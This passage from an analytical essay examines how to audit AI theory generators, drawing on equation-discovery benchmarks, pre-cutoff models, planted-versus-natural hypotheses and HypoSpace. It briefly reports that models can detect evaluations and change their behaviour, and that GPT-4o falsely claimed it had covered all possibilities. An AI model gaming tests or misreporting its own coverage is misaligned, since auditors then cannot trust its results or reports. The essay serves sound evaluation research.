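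In 111 of the problems, the researchers rearranged a familiar equation. For example, the mean energy stored in a driven oscillator is *E* = ¼*m*(ω² + ω₀²)*x*², where *m* is the mass, *x* the amplitude, and ω and ω₀ the driving and natural frequencies. In the rearranged problem, the energy is given and the mass is the quantity to find. The researchers kept the rearranged equations within the originals' range of lengths and removed any that a language model could solve without data.

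The other 128 problems combine textbook terms with invented ones. The rate of a chemical reaction might depend on the usual term −*kA*, where *A* is a concentration, plus an invented term such as *kA*²/(1 + β*A*⁴).

The rearranged equations were much harder than familiar ones of the same length, even among the shortest. That suggests the models were relying on the usual forms, although two formulas of equal length can differ in how hard they are to fit. The best system at release solved 31.5% of the rearranged problems. Shojaee and colleagues give a best score of 28.1% for the composed problems, but that is for materials science alone. Across all four sciences, the best system solved about 14% of them.

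At release, three models solved only 2% to 7% of the rearranged problems without data. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) repeated this test with newer models, and GPT-4.1 solved 35.1% and o4-mini 34.2%. Both did better without data than the best system at release had done with it. On the oscillator problem, o4-mini worked out the energy from standard physics and solved for the mass.

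So the filter for memorized problems worked for the models of its time but not for later ones. If a system built on GPT-4.1 scored 50% with data, its search rate under the formula would be (50 − 35.1)/(100 − 35.1), or about 23%. *LLM-SRBench* is still in use, for example in *LLM-Based Scientific Equation Discovery via Physics-Informed Token-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026), and any new score on the rearranged problems should be reported with the same model's no-data score.

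### Changing the laws of physics

Zheng and colleagues started with 12 physical laws, altered their operators or exponents, and adjusted the units of a constant so that the equations stayed consistent. For example, gravity might become proportional to *m*₁*m*₂/*d*^1.5 instead of *m*₁*m*₂/*d*². One or two changes produce an easy law, one or two more make it medium, and another one or two make it hard.

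This gave 108 altered laws. Each appears alone, in a simple simulated system, and in a complex one, which makes 324 tasks. The model has to choose its own experiments, with at most 10 rounds of 20 measurements. In the two kinds of system, it also has to use other equations it knows to isolate the unknown law. Without data, none of the three models tested, including GPT-4.1, solved any task, even when told that the law had changed.

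The table gives the share of laws that four of the 11 models recovered with data.

| Model | Easy law alone | Hard law alone | Hard law, complex system | All tasks | All tasks, with code interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.3% | 87.5% | 40.3% | 75.9% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 69.4% | 16.7% | 65.4% | 63.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93.1% | 40.3% | 5.6% | 50.6% | 40.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 16.7% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 5.8% | 18.9% |

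These models are from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of the limits of current models. But GPT-5's results are good evidence that a language model can find a law it could not have memorized, because when it studied laws in isolation, its score hardly fell as the laws differed more from their textbook versions.

The decline in the other models is harder to interpret, because hard laws are more complex as well as less familiar. PySR, a genetic programming tool with no textbook knowledge, recovered 83% of the easy altered laws for the speed of sound, 25% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. So at least part of the difficulty is unrelated to memory.

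The code interpreter helped weak models, which struggle with arithmetic, but stronger models did slightly or considerably worse with it. Zheng and colleagues think the stronger models used code to refine a formula that was good enough and stopped exploring too early. They found that Gemini 2.5 Flash used fewer words associated with exploration, such as "alternatively", once it could run code, but they call this evidence suggestive rather than causal. GPT-5 lost only 2.6 points, which is close to the 2.4-point standard deviation of its scores with code across four runs.

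One example shows how memory can cause an omission. The altered law made heat proportional to *c*^2.5, where *c* is the specific heat. Without code, Gemini 2.5 Flash worked out the exponent from the measurements. With code, it tested whole-number exponents, found that none fit, and submitted the textbook law, which its tests had ruled out.

### Familiar and new parts of the same law

A newer benchmark separates the part of a law that a model could have memorized from the part it has to discover. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 118 problems from current research. For each problem, they added new structure to a published formula, fitted the result to the real data, and built a simulator that models can query. For example, they extended a formula for ground shaking in earthquakes with a term for the energy that rock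 absorbs over distance.

They also asked 14 models to write each published formula from a list of its variables, without data. Eleven of the formulas were recalled by all 14 models, and 46 were recalled by none. Claude Opus 5.5 recalled the most, 44.1% of the formulas.

On average, the models recovered the published part of the law in 92% of the tasks where every model knew the formula and in 61% of those where none did. They recovered the complete altered law in 12% to 13% of tasks in both groups, so familiarity helped only with the published part. These rates imply that a model that had recovered the published part went on to find all the new structure about 14% of the time if the formula was well known, and about 20% if it wasn't. Familiarity might even have made the models stop sooner, although the well-known formulas may differ from the others in other ways.

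GPT-6 did much better than average. It recovered the complete law in 42% of all tasks and 39% of those where no model knew the published formula, so memory can't account for most of its success. All 14 models recovered the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, but none found what the researchers had added to it. Some of these misses may be reasonable. The simulators include noise, and a faithful generator would often leave out a term whose effect is small by comparison.

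Final answers also understate what a generator has considered. In a related test on real data, Huang and colleagues scored the models' intermediate formulas as well as the ones they submitted. Several models had found formulas about as good as the leading models' but submitted worse ones. When a theory generator has a separate scorer, an auditor should therefore count a law as recovered if it appears anywhere among the proposals.

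### Models trained only on older text

Another way to rule out memory is to train a model only on text from before a discovery, then see whether it can make the discovery itself. *Introducing talkie* (Willison, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931. The Decoder's *here is what an llm that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* treats whether such models can anticipate later discoveries as an open question. It mentions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested testing whether a model trained only on text up to 1911 could derive general relativity.

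The GPT-1900 project has tried something similar on a small scale. Its developer's page for *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* describes an intermediate model trained to explain why 19th-century physics fails to account for the photoelectric effect, blackbody radiation and radioactive decay. The model had a physics score of 0.58. However, explaining why an old theory fails is easier than proposing quantum theory, and the developer knew to choose those three phenomena only because later physicists had shown that they mattered.

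The score may also reflect leakage of information from after the cutoff. According to the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a stricter version, the standard base model includes some data from after 1900. The model that scored 0.58 appears to use that base.

Wrong dates are one source of leakage. A library may catalog a scanned treatise under its original date, 1890, even though the copy has a preface from 1925. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trains models on Polish text from before 1918, therefore treats each date as a claim to audit. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for leakage with questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. Correct answers about events after 1913 suggest a leak, but the model could also have learned about earlier events from modern accounts.

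A cutoff can also take away too much. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) found that a classical Chinese model's knowledge faded gradually, starting before its nominal cutoff of 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate its later material end in 1820. Such a model might fail to make a discovery because it has seen too little of the evidence that led to it. A cutoff very close to the discovery instead leaves too much in. *GPT-1905* has a cutoff just before Einstein's paper on special relativity, but its training text covers Lorentz's electron theory, which already contained much of the mathematics.

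The tokenizer, which splits text into the units that a model processes, can also leak later knowledge. *SciTBERT* (2026) warns that a tokenizer built from the full corpus can encode vocabulary that is newer than the training text. If "photon" has its own unit, the model's vocabulary contains a trace of a concept that its training text lacks.

Variable names are a problem for modern models too. *NewtonBench* calls the inputs to its gravity problem "mass1", "mass2" and "distance", which identifies the law and reveals which quantities matter. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measured the effect of names in a different task. A language model had to pick which of two theories was a reinterpretation, in three historical cases and two invented ones. It was right in 87% of 60 trials with the original names, but only 48% after the researchers renamed everything, close to the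 50% expected from guessing.

The paper concludes that the model behaved as though it were recalling the answers. But removing the names also lowered accuracy in the invented cases, from 83% to 25%, even though there was no history to recall, so the names must have provided some useful meaning there. In the relativity case, the model was right every time without the names, perhaps because it recognized the equations. With only five cases, the test can't separate these effects.

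Researchers can also test a modern model on results published after its training ended. In *InquiTree* (2026), agents did worse on papers published after their training cutoff than on earlier ones. This is consistent with memory, but the newer papers may also have been harder. Blocking only the retrieval of newer papers is an even weaker test, because the model may have seen them in training. *IdeaScientist* (2026), which blocked retrieval of papers published from 2026 onward, cautions that this may have happened with some of them.

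### Whether altered laws are a fair test

No real physical law has gravity falling with *d*^1.5, and a generator with sensible priors should assign such a law a low probability. Tests on altered laws may therefore underestimate how well a generator would do with natural ones. Knowledge of symmetries, units and similar systems narrows the search in real science, but some alterations make that knowledge misleading.

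This objection has some force, but a low prior doesn't explain failures in *NewtonBench*'s main tests. The data there are noise-free, so a few well-chosen measurements can rule out the textbook law completely. Huang and colleagues also used more natural alterations, which they screened for physical plausibility and fitted to real data. Even GPT-6 failed to recover the complete law in 58% of those tasks.

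If Newton's law explains the data, a generator should propose it, and recalling it from memory saves computation. But the auditor wants to know what else the generator would propose, especially when the right explanation is not in any textbook, and a recalled law provides almost no evidence about that.

### Matching familiar and altered problems

To tell search from memory, an auditor can give the generator a familiar and an altered version of the same problem, each with and without meaningful names. The table shows what three simple explanations predict for a generator that recovers 72% of familiar laws when the names are present. The other figures are invented for illustration.

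| Explanation | Familiar, named | Familiar, unnamed | Altered, named | Altered, unnamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It recalls the answers | 72% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Its knowledge helps it search | 72% | 50% | 72% | 50% |
| It searches using the data alone | 72% | 72% | 72% | 72% |

If names help only with familiar laws, the generator is probably recalling answers. If they help equally with altered laws, it is using knowledge in a way that should carry over to new problems. If they make it do worse on altered laws, it is probably defaulting to the textbook version, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did with heat. A high score on familiar laws without names is harder to interpret, because the model may recognize a law from its shape.

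The familiar and altered versions of a law need the same noise, number of measurements and scoring rule. In *NewtonBench*, a noise level of just 0.0001 cut GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%. If the familiar version used real measurements and the altered one a perfect simulator, noise could lower the familiar score and hide the effect of memory. The auditor should also run a search program without textbook knowledge, such as PySR, on both versions. If it finds the altered laws less often, the alteration has made the search harder, and the gap between the generator's scores would overstate its reliance on memory.

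Existing benchmarks supply parts of this design. *LLM-SRBench* matches familiar and rearranged equations by length but keeps the names. *NewtonBench* has controlled noise but doesn't include the original laws as tasks. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) includes a simulated room with ordinary physics as the familiar version, and 14 scenes that each change one of that room's laws.

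## Do planted hypotheses stand in for natural ones?

A generator that recovers an altered law can't have copied it from a textbook, but an auditor still invented that law. The hypotheses that matter in real use are natural ones, which nobody constructed for a test. As with error seeding, recovery rates on planted hypotheses are a good guide to how many natural ones the generator omits only if it finds both kinds about equally often. Otherwise it can recover every planted hypothesis and still omit many natural ones.

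### How a generator can pass every test

The generator may have trained on cases like the tests. Amortized samplers usually learn from simulated data, and the auditor may well use the same simulator. If that simulator breaks only one part of a machine at a time, the generator can learn to find any fault that occurs alone without learning to propose two faults at once. Tests from the same simulator won't reveal this gap.

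Simulated data can also be too clean. Real records have gaps, drifting sensors and wrong dates, and each adds theories for the generator to consider. A generator that finds a leak within 100 draws on clean data may need far more on messy data.

Planted theories can also be too simple. If the auditor draws them from a prior that favors short theories, they will almost never include a very long one, even if it would have a high posterior on some real data set.

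A generator with any of these faults is audit-aware, even if nobody intended it. Its behavior may also change if it recognizes the test. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can detect evaluations and adjust their behavior.

### A bound on the difference

Let *x* be everything the generator receives, including names and instructions as well as measurements. Let *m*(*x*) be the probability that it misses a hypothesis it should have proposed for *x*. If *P*(*x*) and *N*(*x*) are the probabilities of input *x* among planted and natural cases, the two miss rates are Σ*P*(*x*)*m*(*x*) and Σ*N*(*x*)*m*(*x*). The natural rate exceeds the planted one by

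Σ(*N*(*x*) − *P*(*x*)) × *m*(*x*)

This sum is largest if the generator always fails on inputs that are more common among natural cases and never fails on the others. It then equals the total of *N*(*x*) − *P*(*x*) over the inputs where *N* is larger, which is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Swapping *P* and *N* gives the same limit in the other direction, so

|natural miss rate − planted miss rate| ≤ total variation distance

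In the invented example below, the planted and natural cases differ only in how often each kind of data occurs. The distance is 0.15 + 0.25 = 0.40.

| Kind of data | Share of planted cases | Share of natural cases | Miss rate, generator 1 | Miss rate, generator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 70% | 30% | 2% | 0% |
| Noisy | 25% | 40% | 10% | 100% |
| Contradictory | 5% | 30% | 50% | 100% |
| All planted cases | | | 6.4% | 30% |
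| All natural cases | | | 19.6% | 70% |

Generator 2 reaches the limit, with a gap of 40 percentage points. Generator 1's gap is only 13 points, but that generator misses natural hypotheses three times as often as planted ones. From Generator 1's planted miss rate and the distance alone, an auditor could conclude only that its natural miss rate was at most 46.4%. To conclude that it was below 10%, the auditor would need a distance of less than 0.036.

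An auditor who also knew the miss rate for each kind of data could weight those rates by the natural shares and get 19.6% directly. But this works only if the auditor has sorted the cases by the features that make hypotheses hard to find.

The bound assumes that the miss rate depends only on the input. This assumption fails if the developers audit one version of the generator and deploy another, or allow it fewer draws after deployment. It can also fail because of how the auditor defines a miss. Suppose a rise in temperature always comes from a faulty sensor in the tests but sometimes comes from a leak in reality, with identical readings. A generator that always proposes the faulty sensor recovers every planted hypothesis but misses every leak, even though the distance between the test readings and the real ones is zero.

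The auditor can fix this by measuring the distance between pairs, each made up of data and their true explanation, but the true explanations of natural cases are usually unknown. Alternatively, the auditor could count a miss whenever the generator omits a hypothesis with a posterior probability of at least 5%. This definition depends only on the data, but applying it requires knowing the posteriors.

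### What a classifier can show

Nobody knows *P* and *N* for realistic data, so the auditor has to estimate the distance from examples. One way is to train a classifier to tell planted inputs from natural ones, then test it on equal numbers of new examples of each. The natural examples don't need known explanations, so they are fairly easy to collect.

If *A* is the set of inputs that the classifier labels natural, its accuracy is

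½*N*(*A*) + ½(1 − *P*(*A*)) = ½ + ½(*N*(*A*) − *P*(*A*))

The difference *N*(*A*) − *P*(*A*) can't exceed the total variation distance, so the distance is at least 2 × accuracy − 1. Apart from sampling error, 70% accuracy implies a distance of at least 0.40, and 95% accuracy implies at least 0.90. The auditor can then look at which features distinguished the planted hypotheses from the natural ones and build better plants.

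A classifier can show that plants are bad, but not that they are good. If its accuracy is 50%, the calculation shows only that the distance is at least zero. The plants may be excellent, or the classifier may have needed more examples or a better design.

The estimate can be very far from the true distance. A simulator that starts from a 32-bit random seed can produce at most about 4.3 billion data sets. A real table of 5,000 precise measurements will almost never match one of them exactly, so the true distance is close to 1 even if the simulator is otherwise perfect, yet no ordinary classifier would be able to tell the simulated tables from real ones.

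The difference probably wouldn't affect the generator either, so the bound is much too pessimistic in this case. The miss rates differ only to the extent that the generator's misses depend on the difference between the inputs. A classifier that labeled each input natural with probability *m*(*x*) would have an accuracy of ½ plus half the gap between the miss rates. If no classifier as flexible as the generator could exceed 52% accuracy, the gap would be at most four percentage points. But an auditor who fails to train a better classifier hasn't shown that none exists.

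### Artificial bugs and real ones

Software engineers have compared artificial faults with real ones for decades. Many of their studies use mutants, which are copies of a program with one small change, such as a plus sign in place of a minus. Engineers then count how many mutants a set of tests catches.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) made the best-known case for mutants in *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They collected 357 real faults from five Java programs and generated 230,000 mutants. For 73% of the faults, adding a test that exposed the fault helped the developers' tests catch at least one more mutant. In a separate comparison of sets of automatically generated tests, those that caught more mutants tended to catch more real faults, even when the researchers considered only code that both sets ran.

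For 17% of the faults, Just and colleagues could not think of any kind of small change that would represent them. Fixing most of these faults required a different algorithm rather than a correction to one line. Similarly, an auditor who plants hypotheses by altering one part of a known theory may never test whether the generator can propose a theory with a different structure.

Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018), in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, found that much of the correlation between detecting planted faults and detecting real ones came from the number of tests, since a larger set catches more of both. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 when the number of tests varied, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 when it was fixed. The same could happen with theory generators. If some get 1,000 draws and others 100, those with more draws will recover more planted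 and more natural hypotheses, even if the two kinds of recovery are otherwise unrelated.

The mutants were still useful. Among faults where the difference was statistically significant, the 10% of test sets that caught the most mutants were more likely to catch the real fault than random sets of the same size. The average improvement was 11 percentage points for the Java programs and 46 for the C programs. Papadakis and colleagues also found that most real faults had at least one mutant that behaved very much like them, but only about 1% of mutants behaved even moderately like the fault under study. A few well-chosen planted hypotheses may therefore be more useful than many arbitrary ones.

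Evidence against using planted bugs as stand-ins for natural ones comes from tests of fuzzers, programs that feed many varied inputs to other software to make it crash. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time. The fuzzers found 3,421 planted bugs but none of the 50 or more publicly reported natural bugs in the same programs.

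The count of zero natural bugs found probably understates what the fuzzers can do. Most of the natural bugs were hard to detect without a memory checker, which the researchers had left off because the planted bugs crashed the programs even without it. Another 17 needed command-line options that the tests didn't use. In a later experiment, improved fuzzers occasionally found three of the four known bugs in one program. The original result was therefore partly due to a set-up that suited the planted bugs, and an auditor could easily make the same mistake with planted hypotheses.

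The planted bugs were also easier to reach. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of 204 planted bugs were at most one step away from code that the fuzzers reached quickly. Bundt and colleagues traced two of the natural bugs and found that reaching either one required passing through at least two functions outside that code. Two bugs are far too few to establish that natural bugs are hardly ever within one step, but if that were true, this feature alone would put the total variation distance above 0.8.

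The planted bugs were even easier to find with a list of the program's constants, because many of them triggered when part of the input matched one. One fuzzer, AFL, found 15 of 861 planted bugs on its own and 655 when the researchers gave it this list. The list would help much less with natural bugs that depend on more complicated conditions.

Planted bugs can also give a misleading ranking of fuzzers. According to *Industrial Oriented Evaluation of Fuzzing Techniques* (2021), the fuzzer QSYM found 82 times more planted bugs than AFL in a standard benchmark, but did poorly on the real bugs in a Google test suite.

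In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (2005), Andrews, Briand and Labiche concluded that mutants resembled real software faults, but that faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. If planted hypotheses were likewise harder to generate than natural ones, an audit that used them would overstate how much a generator omits.

Bundt and colleagues still think planted bugs are worth improving, because they are easy to produce and come with known answers. Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2023), in *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, use mutants to compare fuzzers, reasoning that tests that miss artificial bugs will probably miss real ones too. This seems safer than inferring that tests that find artificial bugs will also find real ones. A generator that misses planted hypotheses probably has a real weakness, unless those hypotheses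 are unusually hard, but one that finds them all may only be good at finding planted ones. None of these studies tested theory generators, but they give little reason to treat the recovery rate for planted hypotheses as an estimate of the rate for natural ones.

### Test cases closer to real use

An auditor can avoid some of these problems by testing the generator on hypotheses that researchers confirmed after its training cutoff. The auditor gives the generator only the data available before the cutoff and checks whether it proposes the confirmed hypothesis. Its training data can't include the confirmation but may include earlier speculation, since researchers often discuss a hypothesis for years before confirming it. The auditor should therefore record both when researchers first proposed the hypothesis and when they confirmed it.

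These natural cases are not a random sample of natural hypotheses, because researchers confirm only ideas that occurred to somebody and seemed worth testing. A generator could do well on these cases and still omit the hazards that everybody overlooks.

Another source is real data with an explanation that investigators have verified but not published. A factory might have sensor readings from before a breakdown and the report of the mechanics who took the machine apart. Such cases take work to prepare. Just and colleagues started with 1,179 changes that developers had marked as bug fixes and kept only the 357 for which they could reproduce the fault and separate the fix from other changes. This filtering probably favors faults with one clear cause.

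Auditors who need more cases can plant hypotheses in real data by keeping a table's noise, gaps and variable names and changing only the outcomes, so that they depend on one additional cause. This preserves more of the original than OpenHypBench did. Auditors can then check whether a classifier can tell the altered tables from untouched ones.

However, using real material isn't enough. Bundt and colleagues planted bugs in real programs, but their main planting tool could place them only along paths that a known input followed. An auditor who adds effects only to variables that analysts routinely check would repeat this mistake. Bundt and colleagues recommend placing bugs farther from commonly used code and giving them more complicated triggers, and both suggestions have obvious equivalents for hypotheses.

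Even a small set of natural hypotheses can help check the planted ones. If a generator recovers 90% of the planted hypotheses but 60% of the natural ones with the same number of draws, the planted ones are probably too easy.

### Theorizer and later papers

*Theorizer*, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes a system that generates theories from scientific papers. Given a topic, the system retrieves up to 100 papers, extracts their relevant results, and proposes laws with a stated scope and supporting evidence. Ai2 released it in January 2026 along with a test against later research.

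Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*. Theorizer's language model, GPT-4.1, had a reported training cutoff of June 2024, and the system could also read papers up to June 2025. A language model turned each law into about five specific predictions. The researchers then searched papers from July to December 2025 for experiments that tested those predictions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each paper supported or contradicted them. In total, the researchers checked 2,983 laws against 4,554 papers.

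They compared Theorizer with the same language model working from memory, and asked each for either accurate or novel theories.

| Theories requested | Source of knowledge | Predictions supported, when tested | Laws tested by at least one later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Memory only | 88% | 45% |
| Accurate | Retrieved papers | 90% | 51% |
| Novel | Memory only | 34% | 4% |
| Novel | Retrieved papers | 61% | 16% |

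The third column is a useful measure of accuracy because the model can't have memorized results from after its cutoff. It probably overstates accuracy somewhat, since researchers often don't publish negative results, as Jansen and colleagues acknowledge. Reading papers helped most with novel theories, although few later papers tested those.

In the last column, Jansen and colleagues use "recall" for the share of Theorizer's own laws that somebody later tested, rather than its usual meaning, the share of correct answers that a system finds. The column therefore doesn't measure coverage. A system that proposed a single safe law would score 100% on both measures if one later paper confirmed it, however many other discoveries it had failed to anticipate.

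The paper does contain some evidence about omission. When researchers repeatedly asked the model for theories on the same topic from memory, it soon produced almost nothing but duplicates. Other theories were still possible, since the model proposed different ones when given papers. It also missed theories when it had papers. About 32% of the theories generated from memory had no match among 40 generated with papers, though some of the unmatched theories may not have deserved consideration.

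Theorizer also discards laws it judges too close to well-known claims. That makes sense for a tool meant to give scientists new ideas, but a guardrail needs to cover well-known hazards as well as new ones.

To measure coverage, the researchers could start from a random sample of later findings instead of from Theorizer's laws. They would write a question about each finding's topic without revealing the answer, then calculate the share of findings that Theorizer's laws predicted. They couldn't reuse the 4,554 papers, because they found those by searching for tests of Theorizer's laws, so findings on subjects those laws missed would be underrepresented.

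A low score would still need interpretation, because some discoveries surprise everyone and a faithful generator would have given them little probability based on the earlier evidence. Theorizer could be compared with human experts who propose theories from the same papers. If several experts anticipated a finding and Theorizer never did, a lack of evidence would probably not explain the miss.

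## Does coverage in a small theory language carry over to a large one?

Later discoveries can also be longer and more complicated than anything an auditor has tested. An auditor can measure exactly how much a generator omits only if the language is small enough to list every theory in it, which for causal graphs means five or six variables. At that size the list can replace the generator, so generators are needed only for larger languages, where no exact reference exists.

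People who favor small languages argue that coverage can be measured without guessing only against a complete list of hypotheses, and that a generator that omits hypotheses among 29,281 graphs is unlikely to do better among 10¹⁸. Skeptics reply that a generator may cover a small language for reasons that don't apply to a large one, such as having produced every hypothesis many times during training. Both points seem right, so a failure in a small language is a bad sign, but a pass is reassuring only if coverage doesn't fall much as the language grows.

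### HypoSpace

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HypoSpace*, measured how coverage changes with size. They first released the benchmark in October 2025 and tested seven language models on three kinds of problem:

- **Causal graphs.** The model learns which variables respond when an experimenter disturbs one of them, and proposes graphs that would produce those responses.
- **Stacked blocks.** The model learns which squares of a grid hold blocks when seen from above, and proposes three-dimensional arrangements in which no block floats. If stacks can be up to three blocks high, three occupied squares allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements.
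- **Genetic interactions.** The model learns whether each parent has a trait and whether their offspring has it, and proposes logical expressions built from operators such as AND, OR and NOT.

For each problem, a program lists every admissible hypothesis, meaning every one consistent with the observations. The model makes as many proposals as there are hypotheses on the list, and each prompt includes its earlier proposals. Validity is the share of proposals that are admissible, uniqueness is the share that don't repeat an earlier one, and recovery is the share of the list that the model produces. Suppose four hypotheses are admissible and a model proposes P, P, Q and an inadmissible R. Its validity and uniqueness are both 75%, but its recovery is 50%.

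The table gives recovery rates to the nearest percent.

| Problem | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude Opus 4 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graphs, 4 variables | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 78 | 61 | 24 |
| Graphs, 5 variables | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 65 | 38 | 18 |
| Graphs, 6 variables | 99 | 99 | 100 | 80 | 51 | 7 | 2 |
| Blocks, easy | 100 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 100 | 59 | 19 |
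| Blocks, medium | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 78 | 31 | 9 |
| Blocks, hard | 99 | 95 | 100 | 85 | 49 | 14 | 6 |
| Genetics, easy | 100 | 100 | 89 | 83 | 70 | 38 | 29 |
| Genetics, medium | 72 | 72 | 51 | 54 | 48 | 27 | 15 |
| Genetics, hard | 48 | 47 | 37 | 36 | 24 | 14 | 11 |

Validity can stay high while recovery falls. On graphs with six variables, 98% of DeepSeek-R1's proposals were valid, but it recovered only 80% of the list. For GPT-4o, 73% were valid and it recovered 7%. On the hard genetics problems, validity also fell, to 65% for GPT-5, so repetition explains only part of the loss in recovery.

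Three models recovered close to 100% of the hypotheses on graphs and blocks, so Chen and colleagues tested them on larger sets. Every proposal was still valid, but the models recovered 58% to 72% of the 160 admissible graphs and 65% to 79% of the 125 block arrangements.

Chen and colleagues call this mode collapse, the repetition of a few favored hypotheses, but the figures alone don't establish that. A sampler that drew uniformly and independently from 125 arrangements would also repeat itself, and would recover on average only 63% of them in 125 draws. The models should have easily beaten this figure because they could read their earlier proposals, but they may have repeated themselves because they lost track of a long list rather than because they favored a small part of it.

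The hard genetics problems provide better evidence of favoritism. Tripling the number of draws would raise an even sampler's recovery from 63% to 95%, but it changed the recovery of the three models tested by +1.8, −1.4 and −9.9 percentage points. Making the output more random didn't consistently help either. Recovery also depended on the number of operators in the expression. GPT-5 recovered 68% of expressions with up to three operators, but all seven models recovered 0% of those with four or five.

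In a separate problem with 40 admissible expressions, GPT-4o found nine and then wrote that it had covered the possibilities systematically. A generator's own report that it has finished is therefore poor evidence of coverage.

The genetics scores are a poor measure of omitted posterior mass for two reasons. First, HypoSpace gives every admissible hypothesis equal credit, whereas a prior that penalizes length would give most of the probability to short ones. Second, many of the expressions are different ways of writing the same prediction. Two yes-or-no inputs have four combinations, so there are only 2⁴ = 16 possible rules, and the program merges only some of the equivalent expressions. Omitting a long version of a rule would not weaken a guardrail that already had a short one. The models are also from 2024 and 2025, so their scores give little evidence of how large a list current models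 can cover.

### Asking for long hypotheses separately

Chen and colleagues used stratified decoding to try to correct the bias toward short hypotheses. They asked for hypotheses with no operators, then one, then two, and so on, instead of letting the model choose the number. The published percentages imply that the test had 78 admissible expressions, 49 with up to three operators and 29 with more.

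Total recovery rose for four of the seven models and fell for the other three. Grok-4 gained the most on long expressions, going from none to five of the 29, but lost two short ones. GPT-5 found one long expression but lost seven short ones. DeepSeek-R1's recovery fell from 20 expressions to five.

Even this partial gain depended on having the complete list of admissible expressions. The researchers used it to divide the draws among the lengths in proportion to how many expressions each length had. In a large language, an auditor would have to guess these proportions. Still, asking for each length separately takes little effort, and it can show that a generator is able to propose long hypotheses that it normally leaves out.

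### A case with real genetic data

HypoSpace also includes a problem based on measurements of six related yeast genes. Researchers had disabled each gene alone and seven pairs together, and recorded whether the yeast survived. Chen and colleagues listed every logical rule consistent with these results. The list got shorter as they added results for the pairs, and it shrank most when they added one pair whose joint loss killed the yeast. A complete list is useful here because it shows which experiment would rule out the most explanations.

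GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovered all the rules, and DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 85.7%. The other three models proposed no valid rule. Chen and colleagues write that over 100 hypotheses remained and that the models showed the same mode collapse as in the synthetic problems. The scores don't fit that description well, because four models did well and the other three failed because their proposals were wrong, not repetitive. Every reported percentage is a multiple of one-seventh, which suggests that the final list had only seven rules. If so, the case shows that complete lists are feasible for some real data, but it is too small to test whether coverage carries over to a larger theory language.

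### How many hypotheses a peaked generator can find

Chen and colleagues also derive a limit on what extra draws can achieve. Suppose *K* favored hypotheses together receive a share *a* of a generator's proposals. In *N* independent draws, the expected number of distinct hypotheses is at most

*K* + *N*(1 − *a*)

The generator can find at most *K* favored hypotheses. It proposes something else *N*(1 − *a*) times on average, and each of those proposals adds at most one new hypothesis.

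Suppose 1,000 hypotheses are admissible and 20 of them receive 99% of the proposals. In 1,000 draws, the generator would find at most 20 + 1,000 × 0.01 = 30 hypotheses on average, or 3% of the list. A generator that proposed every hypothesis equally often would find about 632. To find half the list, the first generator would need at least 48,000 draws on average.

The formula doesn't include the size of the language, so an auditor can use it where no list exists. If 20 hypotheses account for 99% of a large sample of proposals, the auditor can estimate how few new hypotheses another 1,000 draws would add. But this concentration is a fault only if the posterior is less concentrated than the proposals. If those 20 hypotheses hold 99% of the posterior, the generator should propose them 99% of the time. The formula also assumes independent draws, so it doesn't strictly apply to HypoSpace's own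 experiments, where a model could use its earlier proposals to avoid repeats.

### Extending a trend

An auditor could measure coverage in small theory languages of several sizes and extrapolate the trend to the large one. This assumes that whatever produces coverage in the small languages also does so in the large one.

In HypoSpace's block problems, high coverage of small sets of arrangements did not carry over to a larger set. GPT-5 recovered 100% of the arrangements when there were three or nine of them, and 98.8% when there were 27. Extending that trend to 125 would have predicted well over 90%, but GPT-5 recovered 75.2%. One plausible explanation is that it avoided repeats by checking each proposal against the earlier ones, which is easier with 27 arrangements than with 125. Its lead over a sampler that draws uniformly at random, with no memory of earlier draws, fell from 35 percentage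 points with 27 arrangements to 12 with 125. This drop came with a less than fivefold increase in the number of arrangements, whereas going from five variables to ten multiplies the number of causal graphs by about 10¹⁴.

Overall coverage can also collapse when a language has a larger share of long hypotheses, even if the generator's recovery rate at each length stays the same. In the stratified decoding test, GPT-5 initially recovered 61% of the short expressions and none of the long ones. Since 37% were long, its overall recovery was 38%. If 95% had been long, the same rates would have given 3%. Auditors should therefore measure how recovery changes with hypothesis length as well as with language size. If recovery falls with length inside the small language, a high overall score there doesn't justify trusting the generator in a language made up mostly of long hypotheses.

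Theory offers little help with the trend. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) derives an upper limit on the number of training samples a GFlowNet needs for a given accuracy. The limit grows in proportion to

|*S*| × *L* × log(|*S*| / δ)

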